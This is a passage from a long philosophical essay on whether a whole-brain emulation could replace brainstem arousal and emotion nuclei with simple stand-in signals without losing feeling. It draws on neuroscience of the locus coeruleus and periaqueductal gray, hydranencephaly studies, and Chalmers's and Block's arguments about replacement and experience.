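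The argument uses "contents" in two senses, but it needs the second and third premises to be true in the same sense. If the word covers only what an experience is about, such as the door and its colour, the second premise is plausible, but the third is doubtful because of alertness and mood. If it covers everything about how an experience feels, the third premise is much easier to defend, but the second is doubtful because changes in noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine can change how people feel.

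A defender can still say that alertness and mood are states of the forebrain, which the nuclei cause from outside. Nightmares and the moods of people born without noradrenaline show that feeling does not always require the usual signal. But when the nuclei are active, they could still be part of the feeling rather than only a cause of it.

### Telling a constituent from a background condition

Neuroscientists usually look for the neural correlate of an experience. *The No-Report Paradigm* (2022) notes that "correlate" leaves open whether a mechanism causes an experience or constitutes it. Fink's *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* (2016) describes the standard definition, which comes from Chalmers. A neural system is the correlate of an experience if some state of the system is minimally sufficient for it, meaning that the state guarantees the experience and contains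 nothing superfluous.

A state of the visual cortex does not guarantee an experience if the heart has stopped, so a literal list of what is sufficient for experience would have to include a beating heart. Tononi and Koch therefore ask only what is sufficient "under constant background conditions". This is a sensible way to study vision, because the brainstem is in much the same state whether or not a volunteer sees a face. But it cannot show that the brainstem is a background condition, because the experimenter assumes this by holding the brainstem constant.

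Philosophers including Chalmers and Ned Block also distinguish a total correlate from a core correlate. The total correlate is everything in the brain that an experience requires. The core is the part specific to that experience, and in Block's version it is what distinguishes one experience from another. The locus coeruleus belongs at most to the total correlate of seeing a red door rather than a green one, since nothing suggests that it responds differently to the two colours. But its burst of activity is one of the clearest differences in the brain between being startled and being calm, so it is a candidate for the core correlate of being startled. The amygdala and much of the cortex will also differ between those two states, and the distinction does not show whether the burst is part of being startled or only one of its causes.

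Under the philosopher Carl Craver's mutual manipulability test, a part of a system is a component of the mechanism for an activity if changing the part changes the activity and changing the activity changes the part. The locus coeruleus meets the first condition for seeing faint stimuli, since drugs that alter noradrenaline signalling change how well people see. Testing the second would require changing whether someone sees a stimulus and checking whether the locus coeruleus changes too. The nearest evidence comes from Acar and Smith's monkeys, whose locus coeruleus cells responded little to the images and no differently to right and wrong choices. On this test, the locus coeruleus looks like a background condition for seeing.

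The test is less useful for fright. A frightening noise changes activity in the locus coeruleus, but the noise also reaches the brainstem by routes that may not depend on feeling frightened. Nobody knows how to change the fright without changing its causes. Another problem is that the heart would pass both halves of the test, since frightening someone speeds it up and stopping it ends the fright. It could be excluded only by deciding beforehand that it is not part of the relevant system.

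The criteria therefore indicate fairly clearly that the locus coeruleus is probably not a constituent of visual contents, but they don't settle whether it is a constituent of alertness or fear. Settling that would require removing the nucleus while keeping every signal to the forebrain the same, then asking the person whether anything felt different. We would also have to trust the answer, even though the parts of the brain that produced it would have received the same signals as before.

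### How detailed must the signal be?

Even if the enabling view is correct, an emulation still needs an enabling signal. McMahan's switch is either on or off, but even Dehaene and Changeux's simple network needs a signal whose strength is within a certain range. Above a strength of about 1.2, the network ignites repeatedly without any stimulus, and a stimulus that arrives during one of these ignitions usually fails to cause its own. Dehaene and Changeux compare this to people so absorbed in thought that they miss something in plain sight. A builder who set the strength too high could produce an emulation that was awake but often oblivious to its surroundings.

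Small errors within the range would matter too. A 20-millisecond flash is usually long enough to cause ignition at a current of 0.8 but too short at 0.6. A person whose arousal drifted between those values over a morning would see some of these flashes and miss others, while an emulation fixed at 0.8 would see nearly all of them. Both would be conscious, but they would notice and remember different things, and their lives would gradually diverge.

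Ignition may also depend on which chemical carries the signal. In *Catecholamine modulation of frontal cortical ignition during wakefulness, sleep and anesthesia*, Li, Zhao and Dan (2026) tested something like ignition in mice by stimulating the visual cortex with two seconds of laser light and measuring how strongly the anterior cingulate area, in the frontal cortex, responded. Activating dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area strengthened the response in awake mice, and suppressing those cells weakened it. Activating or suppressing the noradrenaline cells of the locus coeruleus had no significant effect. This need not conflict with the results in people, because the laser is a much stronger stimulus than a barely visible image. Noradrenaline may matter most for stimuli near the threshold of awareness, and dopamine for how far a strong signal spreads.

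The signal may also need to respond to effort. In Karampela and colleagues' study, the sleep-deprived volunteers' heart rate averaged 69.6 beats a minute during the task and 65.9 at rest, while the sedated volunteers' heart rate stayed at about 57. The researchers suggest that the tired volunteers released more noradrenaline because they were trying to stay alert, and that the sedative prevented this release in the other group. If that is right, people partly control the conditions that enable their cortex to work. An emulation with a fixed setting could decide to concentrate, but this would not change its noradrenaline level. A global signal could restore this ability if it responded to the right activity in the cortex.

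How much more detail a builder needs depends on the goal. Dreams suggest that a few constant values might be enough to give an emulation some experience. But to give it the experiences the original person would have had in the same situation, the stand-in would have to reproduce every difference in the signal that affects the forebrain. That includes differences between the signals a nucleus sends to different regions, such as those Su and colleagues found in mice. If these differences affect what someone experiences, the emulation would need a local stand-in even on the enabling view.

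The same applies to affect. Even if moods are entirely states of the forebrain and the nuclei only help cause them, an emulation with the wrong serotonin or noradrenaline signal could be anxious when the original person would have been calm, or indifferent to something that person loved.

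## Is feeling generated in the brainstem?

An emulated forebrain could have the wrong moods if it received the wrong serotonin or noradrenaline signal. Several neuroscientists argue that the upper brainstem produces feeling itself, so an emulation without one might have no moods at all. Their theories name different structures and mechanisms. Under some, a builder could replace the locus coeruleus with a number but not the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain. Under others, what the replacement signal responds to matters more than which nucleus is missing.

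### Emotion circuits below the cortex

Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, thought that all mammals inherit a small set of emotion systems whose main circuits lie below the cortex. His list included fear, rage, attachment, play and "seeking", the urge to explore and forage. Solms, who collaborated with him, adds that each system has its own chemicals and receptors. In Panksepp's view, the activity in the fear circuit that makes an animal freeze or flee is also what the animal feels as fear. He thought the cortex can restrain the fear or attach it to an object, but does not create the fear.

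Electrical stimulation helps locate the circuits for emotional behaviour. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews experiments in which researchers stimulated animals' brains at many levels. Stimulating the midbrain, or the thalamus and hypothalamus just above it, was most likely to produce complete, natural-looking behaviour such as exploring, eating or self-defence. Stimulating higher or lower levels more often produced fragments of behaviour.

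Animals can also do most of these things without a cortex. A casual observer would probably notice nothing odd about a rat that had recovered from losing its entire cortex. Such rats climb, groom, swim, play and defend themselves. Both sexes can mate with normal partners, and females that lost the cortex soon after they were born can raise pups to maturity, though their maternal care is incomplete. Rats without a cortex also do as well as intact rats on several learning tests. In 1974 Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély reported that even rats with little left above the thalamus could learn to perform an action to get rewarding stimulation of the hypothalamus.

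These rats behaved as if the stimulation felt good, but an animal might behave this way without feeling anything. A reinforcement learning program also repeats whatever brings it reward, and few people think it enjoys anything. Solms replies that animals without a cortex show more emotion than normal animals, rather than being merely awake, and that the same is true of people with damage to the cortical areas that restrain emotion.

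People, unlike rats, can describe what stimulation feels like. Merker cites three reports, published between 1969 and 1982, in which stimulating the periaqueductal gray produced powerful emotional reactions in conscious patients. Solms cites a patient who became severely depressed during an operation when surgeons stimulated the substantia nigra, a nearby dopamine nucleus. Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a similar case in 1999. Within seconds of the current starting, a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease wept and said she no longer wanted to live. The feeling went away within 90 seconds after the current stopped.

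Solms thinks no better proof is possible that these structures generate feeling. But the patients also had a cortex, and the current may have changed how they felt by changing the signals the midbrain sent to it. Scans of Bejjani's patient during stimulation showed more activity in the frontal cortex. We can tell from her words that a small disturbance in the midbrain can cause misery, but not which part of her brain the misery depended on.

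If Panksepp is right, no level of noradrenaline amounts to fear, and an emulation with only a cortex and four numbers for neuromodulator levels would lack the circuits that produce emotion. Its builder would also have to emulate the hypothalamus, the periaqueductal gray and the connections between them. Numbers might then be good enough to replace some of the arousal systems, but probably not the dopamine cells of the ventral tegmental area, because those cells are part of the seeking system.

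### Choosing what to do next

Merker's theory covers all experience, including feeling. He starts from the fact that every animal can do only one thing at a time, so it has to choose which need to serve, which target to pursue and which movement to make. Each choice depends on the other two. A slightly hungry cat, for example, may ignore a mouse across the yard but pounce on one that runs past its paws. Merker calls this dependence the "selection triangle" and argues that an animal chooses better if all three kinds of information are brought together in one place.

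Merker thinks information about the body's surroundings, needs and possible actions comes together in the midbrain. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain's roof, contains layered maps of where sights, sounds and touches are coming from, and helps turn the eyes, head and body towards them. The hypothalamus and periaqueductal gray supply information about needs, and the substantia nigra about possible actions. Merker proposes that these structures together run a model of a body in a world, centred on a point inside the head and biased by current needs. In his view, to be conscious is to have such a model, and feelings are needs as they appear in it. For example, people seldom notice their breathing while their blood gases stay at normal levels. When the levels become dangerous, people feel suffocation and panic, because they now have to act on the world, for instance by clearing an obstruction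 from the throat.

Anatomically, the midbrain is a sensible place for final decisions. No nerve that drives a muscle begins above it, so the forebrain can influence behaviour only through the narrow junction at the top of the midbrain. This doesn't show that decisions made there would be conscious.

Some of Merker's evidence comes from epilepsy surgery. In 1954 the surgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper summed up 750 operations in which they removed parts of the cortex from patients who were awake and talking. Removing even large pieces never interrupted a patient's consciousness. Stimulating the cortex accidentally set off every kind of seizure except the full electrical pattern of an absence seizure, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and afterwards remembers nothing. Penfield and Jasper concluded that a system in the upper brainstem coordinates the whole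 forebrain and has a crucial role in consciousness. But they denied that this system works alone, and their patients kept a good deal of cortex. The operations are therefore good evidence that consciousness does not depend on any one of the removed pieces, but much weaker evidence that it needs no cortex.

Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually end up in a vegetative state, even if the brainstem survives, which looks like a serious problem for Merker. He replies that such damage also disrupts the parts of the brainstem that used to receive input from the cortex. His best illustration is an experiment James Sprague published in 1966. Sprague removed the rear visual areas on one side of a cat's brain, and the cat seemed blind to everything on the opposite side. He then removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, and the cat could again turn towards moving objects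 in the half of space where it had seemed blind, though it still couldn't recognise patterns there. Part of its blindness had come from the midbrain, which the first operation had disrupted.

The experiment shows that such indirect effects exist, but it doesn't show that they explain the vegetative state. It also suggests that, in an emulation, a crude substitute for part of the brainstem could make an accurately modelled structure next to it work badly, because an adult's cortex and midbrain have adjusted to each other.

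Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, objects that the midbrain is crucial for consciousness only in the sense of being awake, which is different from having experiences. In Merker's model, the midbrain also links an animal's needs to its surroundings. But a well-designed robot could do that too, so Merker needs a further argument that this arrangement amounts to experience. Edelman (2007), in *Consciousness without corticocentrism*, agrees with Merker that consciousness need not depend on a cortex as such, but thinks it first appeared with complex interactions like those between the thalamus and cortex. On this view, a midbrain would need comparably complex interactions to support consciousness.

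Merker's triangle does not include the locus coeruleus or the raphe nuclei. Like his opponents, he accepts that the cortex needs activation from the brainstem to work normally, but he does not consider this activation the essential mechanism of consciousness. A builder who agreed with him could consider replacing the arousal nuclei with numbers, but would have to emulate the superior colliculus, the periaqueductal gray, the hypothalamus and the substantia nigra. Merker also holds that consciousness depends on how the functions of these structures fit together, not on the brain's size or complexity. Software that reproduced this arrangement without copying each neuron might therefore meet his requirement.

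### Children born with almost no cortex

In a rare condition called hydranencephaly, a child loses most or all of the cortex before birth, often because of a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. Doctors have often assumed that these children are vegetative. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four such children at home and judged them all to be conscious. Andersson (2020) writes in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?* that the children interacted socially and seemed capable of joy and suffering.

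Merker later spent a week with five families and filmed their children for four hours. Each child had been born without roughly 80% of the brain, according to Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw*. In games led by familiar adults, the children could go from smiling to giggling, and then to laughter and great excitement. Some children had favourite toys and tunes, and some appeared to have learned that kicking would make a hanging trinket rattle.

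Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, followed this with an online survey of 108 caregivers, whom they recruited through a parents' support group. These are some of the answers:

| Question | Answered yes | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Does your child feel pain? | 96% | 92 |
| Can your child hear? | 93% | 95 |
| Does your child know you and your immediate family? | 91% | 94 |
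| Does your child cry? | 91% | 99 |
| Does your child smile? | 89% | 95 |
| Does your child show fear or dislike? | 67% | 93 |
| Can your child make choices? | 27% | 89 |
| Have you ever seen your child turn to, touch or rub a part of the body that hurt? | 9% | 90 |

Asked about their child's general mood, 59% of caregivers chose "happy", 26% "quiet" and 13% "irritable".

Parents may see more in a child's face than is there. Aleman and Merker reply that the caregivers did not always give the flattering answer. Most said that their child had never rubbed a sore spot and did not give hugs or kisses, although a hopeful parent could easily have remembered an occasion. This is a reasonable defence of the caregivers as observers of behaviour, but it is less convincing about feeling. Of 85 caregivers who explained how their child showed pain, 70 mentioned crying or something like it, so the 96%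 figure mostly reflects what people infer from crying. It is also hard to interpret the finding that few children reportedly rubbed sore spots, because most of them have severe difficulty moving.

The caregivers also reported episodes that resemble losing and regaining consciousness. About 60% had seen their child drift into a blank, unresponsive stare, and most of those who answered a further question found it easy to tell when the child was back. Aleman and Merker think that the child can only be coming back to consciousness, as other children do after an absence seizure. But the caregivers observed only that responsiveness stopped and returned, and it is disputed whether these children experience anything while they are responsive.

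Many of the children have some cortex left, which might produce any feelings they have. Aleman and Merker respond by comparing hearing with sight. Hydranencephaly usually destroys the part of the cortex that handles hearing and often spares some of the part that handles sight, so if the remaining cortex explained what the children can do, they should see better than they hear. But 93% of caregivers said their child could hear, while only 31% said without qualification that their child could see. This makes a good case that hearing in these children depends on the brainstem. The argument applies less easily to affect, because the surviving cortex can also include tissue near the midline, where the cingulate cortex lies, and many neuroscientists connect that area with emotion.

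The children with hydranencephaly also have more than a brainstem. *Hydranencephaly*, a review of the condition, and *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* both report that the thalamus and basal ganglia usually survive along with the midbrain. Even if all the children's smiles expressed pleasure, that pleasure might depend on structures above the brainstem.

The Brains Blog's *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* notes that it is hard to tell whether children who can't speak have experiences, and suggests checking whether their sleep has phases that differ as REM and non-REM sleep do. This test would probably settle little, because brainstem cells help produce REM sleep whether or not the sleeper is dreaming. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes a proposal by Smith that the children have experiences but lack the ordinary ability to use them in thought.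 Researchers comparing theories of consciousness have paid little attention to this proposal. If Smith is right, an emulation with an accurate midbrain and a poor cortex might feel a great deal but be able to do very little in response.

### The periaqueductal gray

In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) propose that the arousal system keeps the brain awake and responsive, while the periaqueductal gray makes the experience pleasant or unpleasant. They say that "arousal alone does not amount to experience". This is the most helpful of the theories for deciding what to replace, because it places the two functions in different parts of the brain.

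The periaqueductal gray has the connections one would expect of a region that generates feeling. It receives pain signals from the spinal cord and input from the hypothalamus, the amygdala and the frontal and insular cortex, and it influences the heart, the voice and the suppression of pain. It consists of several long columns. Stimulating one of the upper columns typically makes an animal flee or cry out, while stimulating a lower one makes it freeze. Sal-Sarria and colleagues think it is unclear whether specific parts of the region produce specific emotions, such as fear or anger.

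Their most direct evidence comes from lesions. In the early 1940s Percival Bailey and Edward Davis destroyed large parts of the periaqueductal gray on both sides in cats and monkeys, and the animals lost nearly every behavioural sign of consciousness. Clinicians have described a few people with similar damage. Smaller lesions confined to the region leave animals awake but emotionally unresponsive, which Motta and colleagues call an "affective blank stare".

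The large lesions are hard to interpret because fibres from the arousal nuclei run close by, and an animal that lost those fibres would stop responding regardless of where feeling comes from. The small lesions avoid this problem but may have removed only the expression of emotion. The periaqueductal gray controls cries, postures and changes in heart rate, so an animal without it might be afraid and unable to show it. People with Parkinson's disease often have stiff, blank faces while feeling as much as anyone else. Sal-Sarria and colleagues equate the blank stare with "non-responsive wakefulness", another name for the vegetative state, but that term is accurate only if the animals have lost awareness as well as expression.

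Human patients could help, since they can describe a loss of feeling that their faces don't show. Sal-Sarria and colleagues report that damage to parts of the periaqueductal gray can lead to emotional blunting, which fits their theory, but they also list chronic pain and panic disorder among the effects of damage. If the region only generated feeling, damage should weaken pain and panic. The region probably also suppresses pain and alarm, so partial damage can increase them. This explanation fits their theory, but it fits equally well with the view that the region regulates feelings that arise elsewhere.

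Fetal development provides a second line of evidence, because the arousal system and the periaqueductal gray mature well before the cortex. By 19 weeks of gestation, the periaqueductal gray has receptors for several transmitters and for opioids. At 23 to 28 weeks, a fetus stops reacting to a repeated vibration but reacts to a new one, and by 28 weeks it alternates between active and quiet sleep. Sal-Sarria and colleagues conclude that a primitive kind of feeling probably begins in the last three months of pregnancy. But this timing doesn't clearly show whether the brainstem or the cortex generates the feeling. The same researchers link bursts of brain activity at 24 weeks to growing connections between the thalamus and cortex and within the cortex, so an immature cortex is already active by the last three months.

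This account also differs from the 2019 view of Solms, one of its authors, that the arousal processes themselves feel like something. If that earlier view is right, replacing the locus coeruleus could remove part of a feeling. Under the newer account, the locus coeruleus helps to keep the emulation awake, and the periaqueductal gray is the part the emulation can't do without.

Suppose a builder follows the 2026 paper, emulates the periaqueductal gray in full and uses a responsive global signal to stand in for noradrenaline. When the door slams in the virtual house, the emulated cells switch towards defence, and the emulation could be frightened even though the noradrenaline signal is crude. But the periaqueductal gray and the arousal nuclei are densely connected in both directions, so the stand-in would have to respond to the emulated region's output and send back a signal it could use. Otherwise,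 the emulation might be too frightened or not frightened enough.

### Must the cortex represent a feeling?

Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown reject all these theories in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* (2017). They accept that circuits below the cortex detect threats and produce freezing, sweating and a racing heart, but they think these circuits work unconsciously and do not themselves create the feeling of fear. In their view, a person feels fear when networks in the cortex that also serve thought and memory represent what is happening, including that it is happening to her. They argue that the same kind of process makes emotions and perceptions conscious, and that the two differ in the information these networks receive.

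One argument for LeDoux and Brown's view is that people can have defensive reactions without reporting fear. People sometimes react physically to a threatening picture that they saw too briefly to notice, and say that they felt no fear. LeDoux and Brown can also explain the stimulation cases. In their account, the electrode changes activity in the midbrain, the change reaches the cortex, and the patient feels dread when the cortex represents it.

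Solms thinks this misunderstands feeling. Seeing and remembering can happen unconsciously, so it makes sense to ask what makes them conscious, but he argues that there is no such thing as a feeling nobody feels. That is a fair point about the word "feeling", but it doesn't show that a particular midbrain state is one. LeDoux and Brown would call the same state a defensive state.

His better argument is that people can lose the parts of the cortex that others consider essential for emotion and still report feelings. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* (Solms and Panksepp, 2012) quotes an interview with one of Antonio Damasio's patients, a man whose insula had been destroyed on both sides by an infection. According to one theory, this area of cortex is where people become aware of themselves as feeling beings. The man said he had a sense of self. When the interviewer asked what he would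 think if told that he wasn't there, he answered that the interviewer must have gone blind and deaf. Solms and Panksepp acknowledge that the case disproves only the theory about the insula. The man still had enough cortex to make a joke, and LeDoux and Brown rely on networks that extend well beyond one area.

Solms also stresses that the cortex depends on the brainstem for consciousness, while the brainstem does not depend on the cortex. The first claim is generally accepted, but it fits equally well with the view that the brainstem only enables consciousness. The second rests on the animals and children without a cortex, who can't report whether they feel anything. Because every description of a feeling has come from someone with a working cortex, more stimulation and lesion studies of the familiar kinds will probably not settle whether the brainstem can generate feeling on its own.

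If LeDoux and Brown are right, the periaqueductal gray is replaceable too. An emulated cortex that received the right signals about danger, pain and bodily change could represent them and so feel fear, whether the signals came from emulated neurons or from a stand-in for the periaqueductal gray. The stand-in would have to send more than a general alarm signal, because a cortex that received only that could not represent the difference between being cornered and being in pain.

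### Feelings as signals about the body

Damasio connects feeling with the state of the body. According to Solms, Damasio first proposed that pleasant feelings register changes that improve an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing, and unpleasant ones register changes that reduce them. He later adopted Panksepp's view that feelings begin in the brainstem. He calls the basic ones homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, pain and feeling too hot or cold. Homeostasis is the process of keeping conditions inside the body within liveable limits.

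Damasio's recent work with Singer, summarised by Sal-Sarria and colleagues, adds a claim about the kind of signal involved. The cortex relies mostly on fast, all-or-nothing spikes travelling along fibres insulated with myelin. Signals from inside the body more often use thin fibres with little or no myelin. These signals are slow and graded, and include chemicals that drift between cells and electrical fields through which neighbouring fibres affect one another without a synapse. In the nucleus of the solitary tract, a cell group in the medulla that receives signals from the heart and gut, nerve signals can mix directly with chemicals from the body. Singer and Damasio think this mixing gives an animal a continuous sense of its own living state. Sal-Sarria and colleagues suggest the same thing happens in the periaqueductal gray.

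Slow signalling can't be enough for feeling, because signals about blood pressure also reach the nucleus of the solitary tract, and Solms gives the control of blood pressure as an example of regulation that people do not feel. Cats stayed awake after an angled cut through the pons, just in front of the trigeminal nerve, separated the forebrain from the medulla, so staying awake doesn't require a connection to the medulla. Nobody knows whether those cats still had feelings. Their hypothalamus could still detect changes in the blood, so they had not lost all information about the body.

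A simulated noradrenaline level of 0.7 is quite similar in form to a living, analogue signal, because neuromodulator levels are slow and graded, and a computer can calculate a smoothly changing quantity as finely as anyone likes. On Damasio's theory, the number lacks a connection to a body. If a stand-in raises noradrenaline whenever the auditory cortex fails to predict a sound, the signal carries no information about hunger, temperature or injury, so it could make the emulation alert without giving it any of the feelings that Damasio considers basic.

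A builder could give the emulation a virtual body with energy stores, a temperature and tissues that can be damaged, and make the stand-ins respond to it. Damasio's early work offers some support for this, since he allowed that the brain can produce feelings by acting as if the body were in a certain state. But if feeling depends on the physical mixing of nerve signals with living chemistry, a virtual body would only simulate that mixing. An emulation on an ordinary computer would then lack feeling, whichever stand-ins it used and however many brainstem neurons it included.

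### Arousal as felt uncertainty

Solms tries to state what feeling does in terms general enough to cover both neurons and mathematics. He uses the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. On this view, living things survive by keeping themselves in a limited range of states, and the brain helps by predicting what its senses, including those inside the body, will register. The difference between what they register and what the brain predicted is the prediction error, e. In a simplified version of Solms's notation, free energy is

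F = ½ × (ω × e² − log ω)

where ω is precision, the confidence that the system places in a signal. The first term makes an error count for more when confidence is high. The second stops the system from ignoring its errors by setting every confidence close to zero. The system can reduce F by acting to change what it senses, by revising its predictions, or by adjusting ω according to

rate of change of ω = ½ × (1/ω − e²)

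Suppose an emulation's virtual body has one unit less water than it should, so the error e is 1. Precision settles at 1, and F is 0.5. If the error doubles before precision can change, F rises to 2. Precision then falls to ¼, which brings F down to about 1.19. To bring F back to 0.5, the emulation has to drink. On Solms's account, it can't learn to expect less water instead, because the body's constitution, not experience, fixes the predictions about basic needs. He argues that in an animal, growing uncertainty about meeting a need is unpleasant, as in thirst, and decreasing uncertainty is pleasant.

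Precision corresponds physiologically to the gain of the neurons that signal errors, and the arousal nuclei adjust that gain. Shine and colleagues represented much the same quantity by σ in their model of the cortex. Solms thinks that setting the gain does more than prepare the cortex to have experiences. He compares precision to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature in physics that sorts molecules by opening and closing a tiny door. Solms identifies consciousness with the demon's activity, whereas most researchers look for it in the molecules that get through, meaning the signals that go on to affect the cortex.

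He does not think every system of this kind feels something. A thermostat, for example, regulates one quantity and has no experiences. Feeling becomes useful when an animal has several needs that it can't measure on one scale, such as food and sleep, and has to rank them in a situation that neither evolution nor learning has prepared it for. In his account, the periaqueductal gray registers the needs that remain unmet after each action, the midbrain determines which is most pressing, and the arousal nuclei adjust the gain accordingly. The feeling fades if the response becomes automatic.

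The equations alone do not explain why any of this should feel like something. A few lines of code could run them for a single variable, and hardly anyone would think that the program felt thirst. Solms concedes that unconscious processes could conceivably do the same job, but says that evolution happened to do it with feeling. That may be true of animals, but it leaves open whether a machine that does the job would feel too. He also thinks that the step from unconscious regulation to feeling was gradual, so the theory gives builders no clear threshold to stay below.

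Solms's account distinguishes between kinds of stand-in. He says one can easily imagine an organism or machine whose preset precision values make its responses automatic. A fixed or scheduled setting fits that description, and by his account it would produce no feeling. A responsive global signal has a different problem. Solms insists that precision is "not a single value", because each sensation, action and prediction needs its own. One number for the whole brain could not make thirst more pressing than tiredness.

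A stand-in might track the virtual body's hunger, thirst, injury and fatigue separately, rank them as circumstances change, and raise the gain of the cortical neurons relevant to the most pressing one. It would contain no neurons, but it would regulate the system's own needs, and Solms looks for the mechanism of feeling in such functions rather than in the tissue that performs them. On his view, the signal that replaced the brainstem might itself be felt. A recording of the original person's arousal signals would be different, because it could send the cortex a realistic pattern of gain without responding to any of the emulation's needs.

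## If the cortex receives the same signals, is anything lost?

If a builder made a perfect local stand-in, the emulated cortex would go through the same states as in a full emulation. When a door slammed, the emulation would jump and say it was frightened, although no modelled brainstem neuron had been active. Assuming an emulated cortex can have experiences at all, would some of the fright be missing?

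### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known arguments about replacing parts of a brain are in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, which says that two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, have exactly the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. A functional organisation consists of components, their possible states, and the rules by which each component's state depends on earlier states and outside inputs. The grain is fine enough if it determines everything the system is able or disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain is probably sufficient.

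His fading qualia argument starts from the idea that he wants to refute:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain has the same fine-grained organisation as the original but no experiences.
2. A surgeon could get from the original to the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job, so that the organisation never changes.
3. Along the way, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade gradually.
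4. If it vanished at a single step, one neuron would make the difference between a rich experience and none. No known law of nature has such a sudden break.
5. If it faded, someone halfway along might see pale pink instead of bright red, and feel a twinge instead of a throbbing headache. Because his organisation is unchanged, he would still say and believe that the red was bright and the headache bad.
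6. It is very implausible that a rational person with nothing wrong with his thinking could be so mistaken about his own experience.

Chalmers concludes that the copy very probably has experiences, though he doesn't consider this a proof. The argument also works for a single nucleus. Suppose being startled required living cells in the locus coeruleus, and a surgeon had replaced half of them with equivalent chips. A slamming door would startle the patient only mildly, but he would insist that it had terrified him.

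Suppose, for the dancing qualia argument, that the silicon copy sees blue where the original sees red. Somewhere in the series between them, there must be two brains that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue. A surgeon installs the silicon version of the differing part in the first brain as a backup, with a switch between the two versions. Each flip would change what the person sees, but his organisation would stay the same, so he would never say or believe that anything had changed, however closely he paid attention. In 1995 Chalmers thought this even harder to accept than fading qualia, though he has since come to consider the fading argument stronger.

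The arousal nuclei are well suited to this test. Chalmers limits the switch to a small part of the brain because replacing half the brain might create a new person, who could not be expected to notice a change. The nuclei contain only about 0.001% of the brain's neurons, so one switch could control all of them within that limit.

Chalmers notes that people might not notice a change in a part of their experience that they aren't attending to, such as the edge of their visual field. This loophole is important for affect because moods are often in the background too. He replies that it would be odd for experience to depend only on organisation when someone attends to it and on something else when they don't. Before flipping the switch, a tester could also ask the person to attend to their mood.

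Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, tries to avoid both sudden loss and fading. If an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and the brain has to be living tissue, then as chips replace neurons it becomes less and less clear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity. Halfway through, there would be no definite answer to whether the person still had his original vivid experience, but he would definitely have no other. So nobody would have a faint experience and believe it was vivid. Mogensen acknowledges that this depends on two controversial assumptions, that consciousness has vague boundaries and that experience is a holistic pattern. His reply is also little help to someone who thinks replacing the nuclei alone would remove a feeling, because a brain with 0.001% of its neurons replaced is still clearly a brain. It would help only if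 the feeling were a pattern within the nuclei.

### What these arguments protect

Chalmers's arguments are about cases where the parts are made of something different but their organisation stays the same. Replacing an emulation's modelled brainstem with a stand-in changes the organisation instead. Both are software and can run on the same hardware, but a full emulation has tens of thousands of modelled cells in the locus coeruleus alone, each with its own inputs and states, while the stand-in may have only a few equations.

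With a cruder stand-in, such as a fixed setting, even the signals to the cortex are different, and Chalmers's arguments give no reason to expect the same experience. He points out that experience fades in everyday life, for example when someone falls asleep, but the person's functioning changes too, and a drowsy person doesn't believe he is wide awake. An emulation whose noradrenaline never surged might similarly have duller fears, and might report that they were duller.

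A perfect local stand-in is harder to classify, because Chalmers's definition allows coarser descriptions. We could treat the whole locus coeruleus as one component that turns inputs into outputs. At that level of detail, the stand-in has the same organisation as the nucleus, and the description still determines everything the emulation would do. But we could also treat the entire brain as one component, and then anything that behaved exactly like a person would have a person's experiences. Chalmers mostly works at the level of neurons, and at that level the stand-in lacks nearly all of the nucleus's organisation.

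In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar accepts the more radical conclusion. He imagines Blocky, whose brain is ordinary except that an enormous automated spreadsheet replaces his visual cortex. The spreadsheet looks up the signals a natural visual cortex would have sent to the rest of the brain and sends them. Pelczar argues that if a switch exchanged the spreadsheet for a living visual cortex, Blocky's beliefs about his experience would not change. He also holds that a sane, sober person can't be wrong about whether his experience has suddenly and dramatically changed, so he concludes that Blocky's experience would not change either.

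The premise about beliefs is easier to accept for the arousal nuclei than for the visual cortex. Beliefs about what one sees might depend partly on the inner workings of the visual cortex, but hardly anyone thinks that the locus coeruleus contains beliefs. Replacing it with a perfect substitute would therefore very probably leave the emulation's beliefs about its own feelings unchanged. The premise that a sane person can't miss a change in their feelings is more doubtful. If feelings depend on the brainstem and beliefs about them depend on the cortex, replacing the brainstem could change the feelings without changing the beliefs.

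### The same outputs from a different process

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that can converse for an hour as sensibly as a person but has "the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers did all the thinking beforehand by listing every possible conversation of that length in which one side always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line.

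Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He rules out only some processes, such as looking up prepared answers. He imagines Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and says it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent.

His argument is about intelligence, but one can have the same doubt about feeling. The stand-in for a nucleus could not really be a lookup table, though. Suppose that a nucleus had only 20 yes-or-no inputs at each step and that its output depended on the last ten steps. The table would need an entry for every possible history:

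2^(20 × 10) = 2^200 ≈ 1.6 × 10^60

This is roughly ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. A practical stand-in would have to calculate its outputs, using internal states that tracked properties such as loudness, familiarity and danger. It would therefore be more like Block's Martians than like his machine. We can't tell from his argument how closely it would have to resemble the real nucleus.

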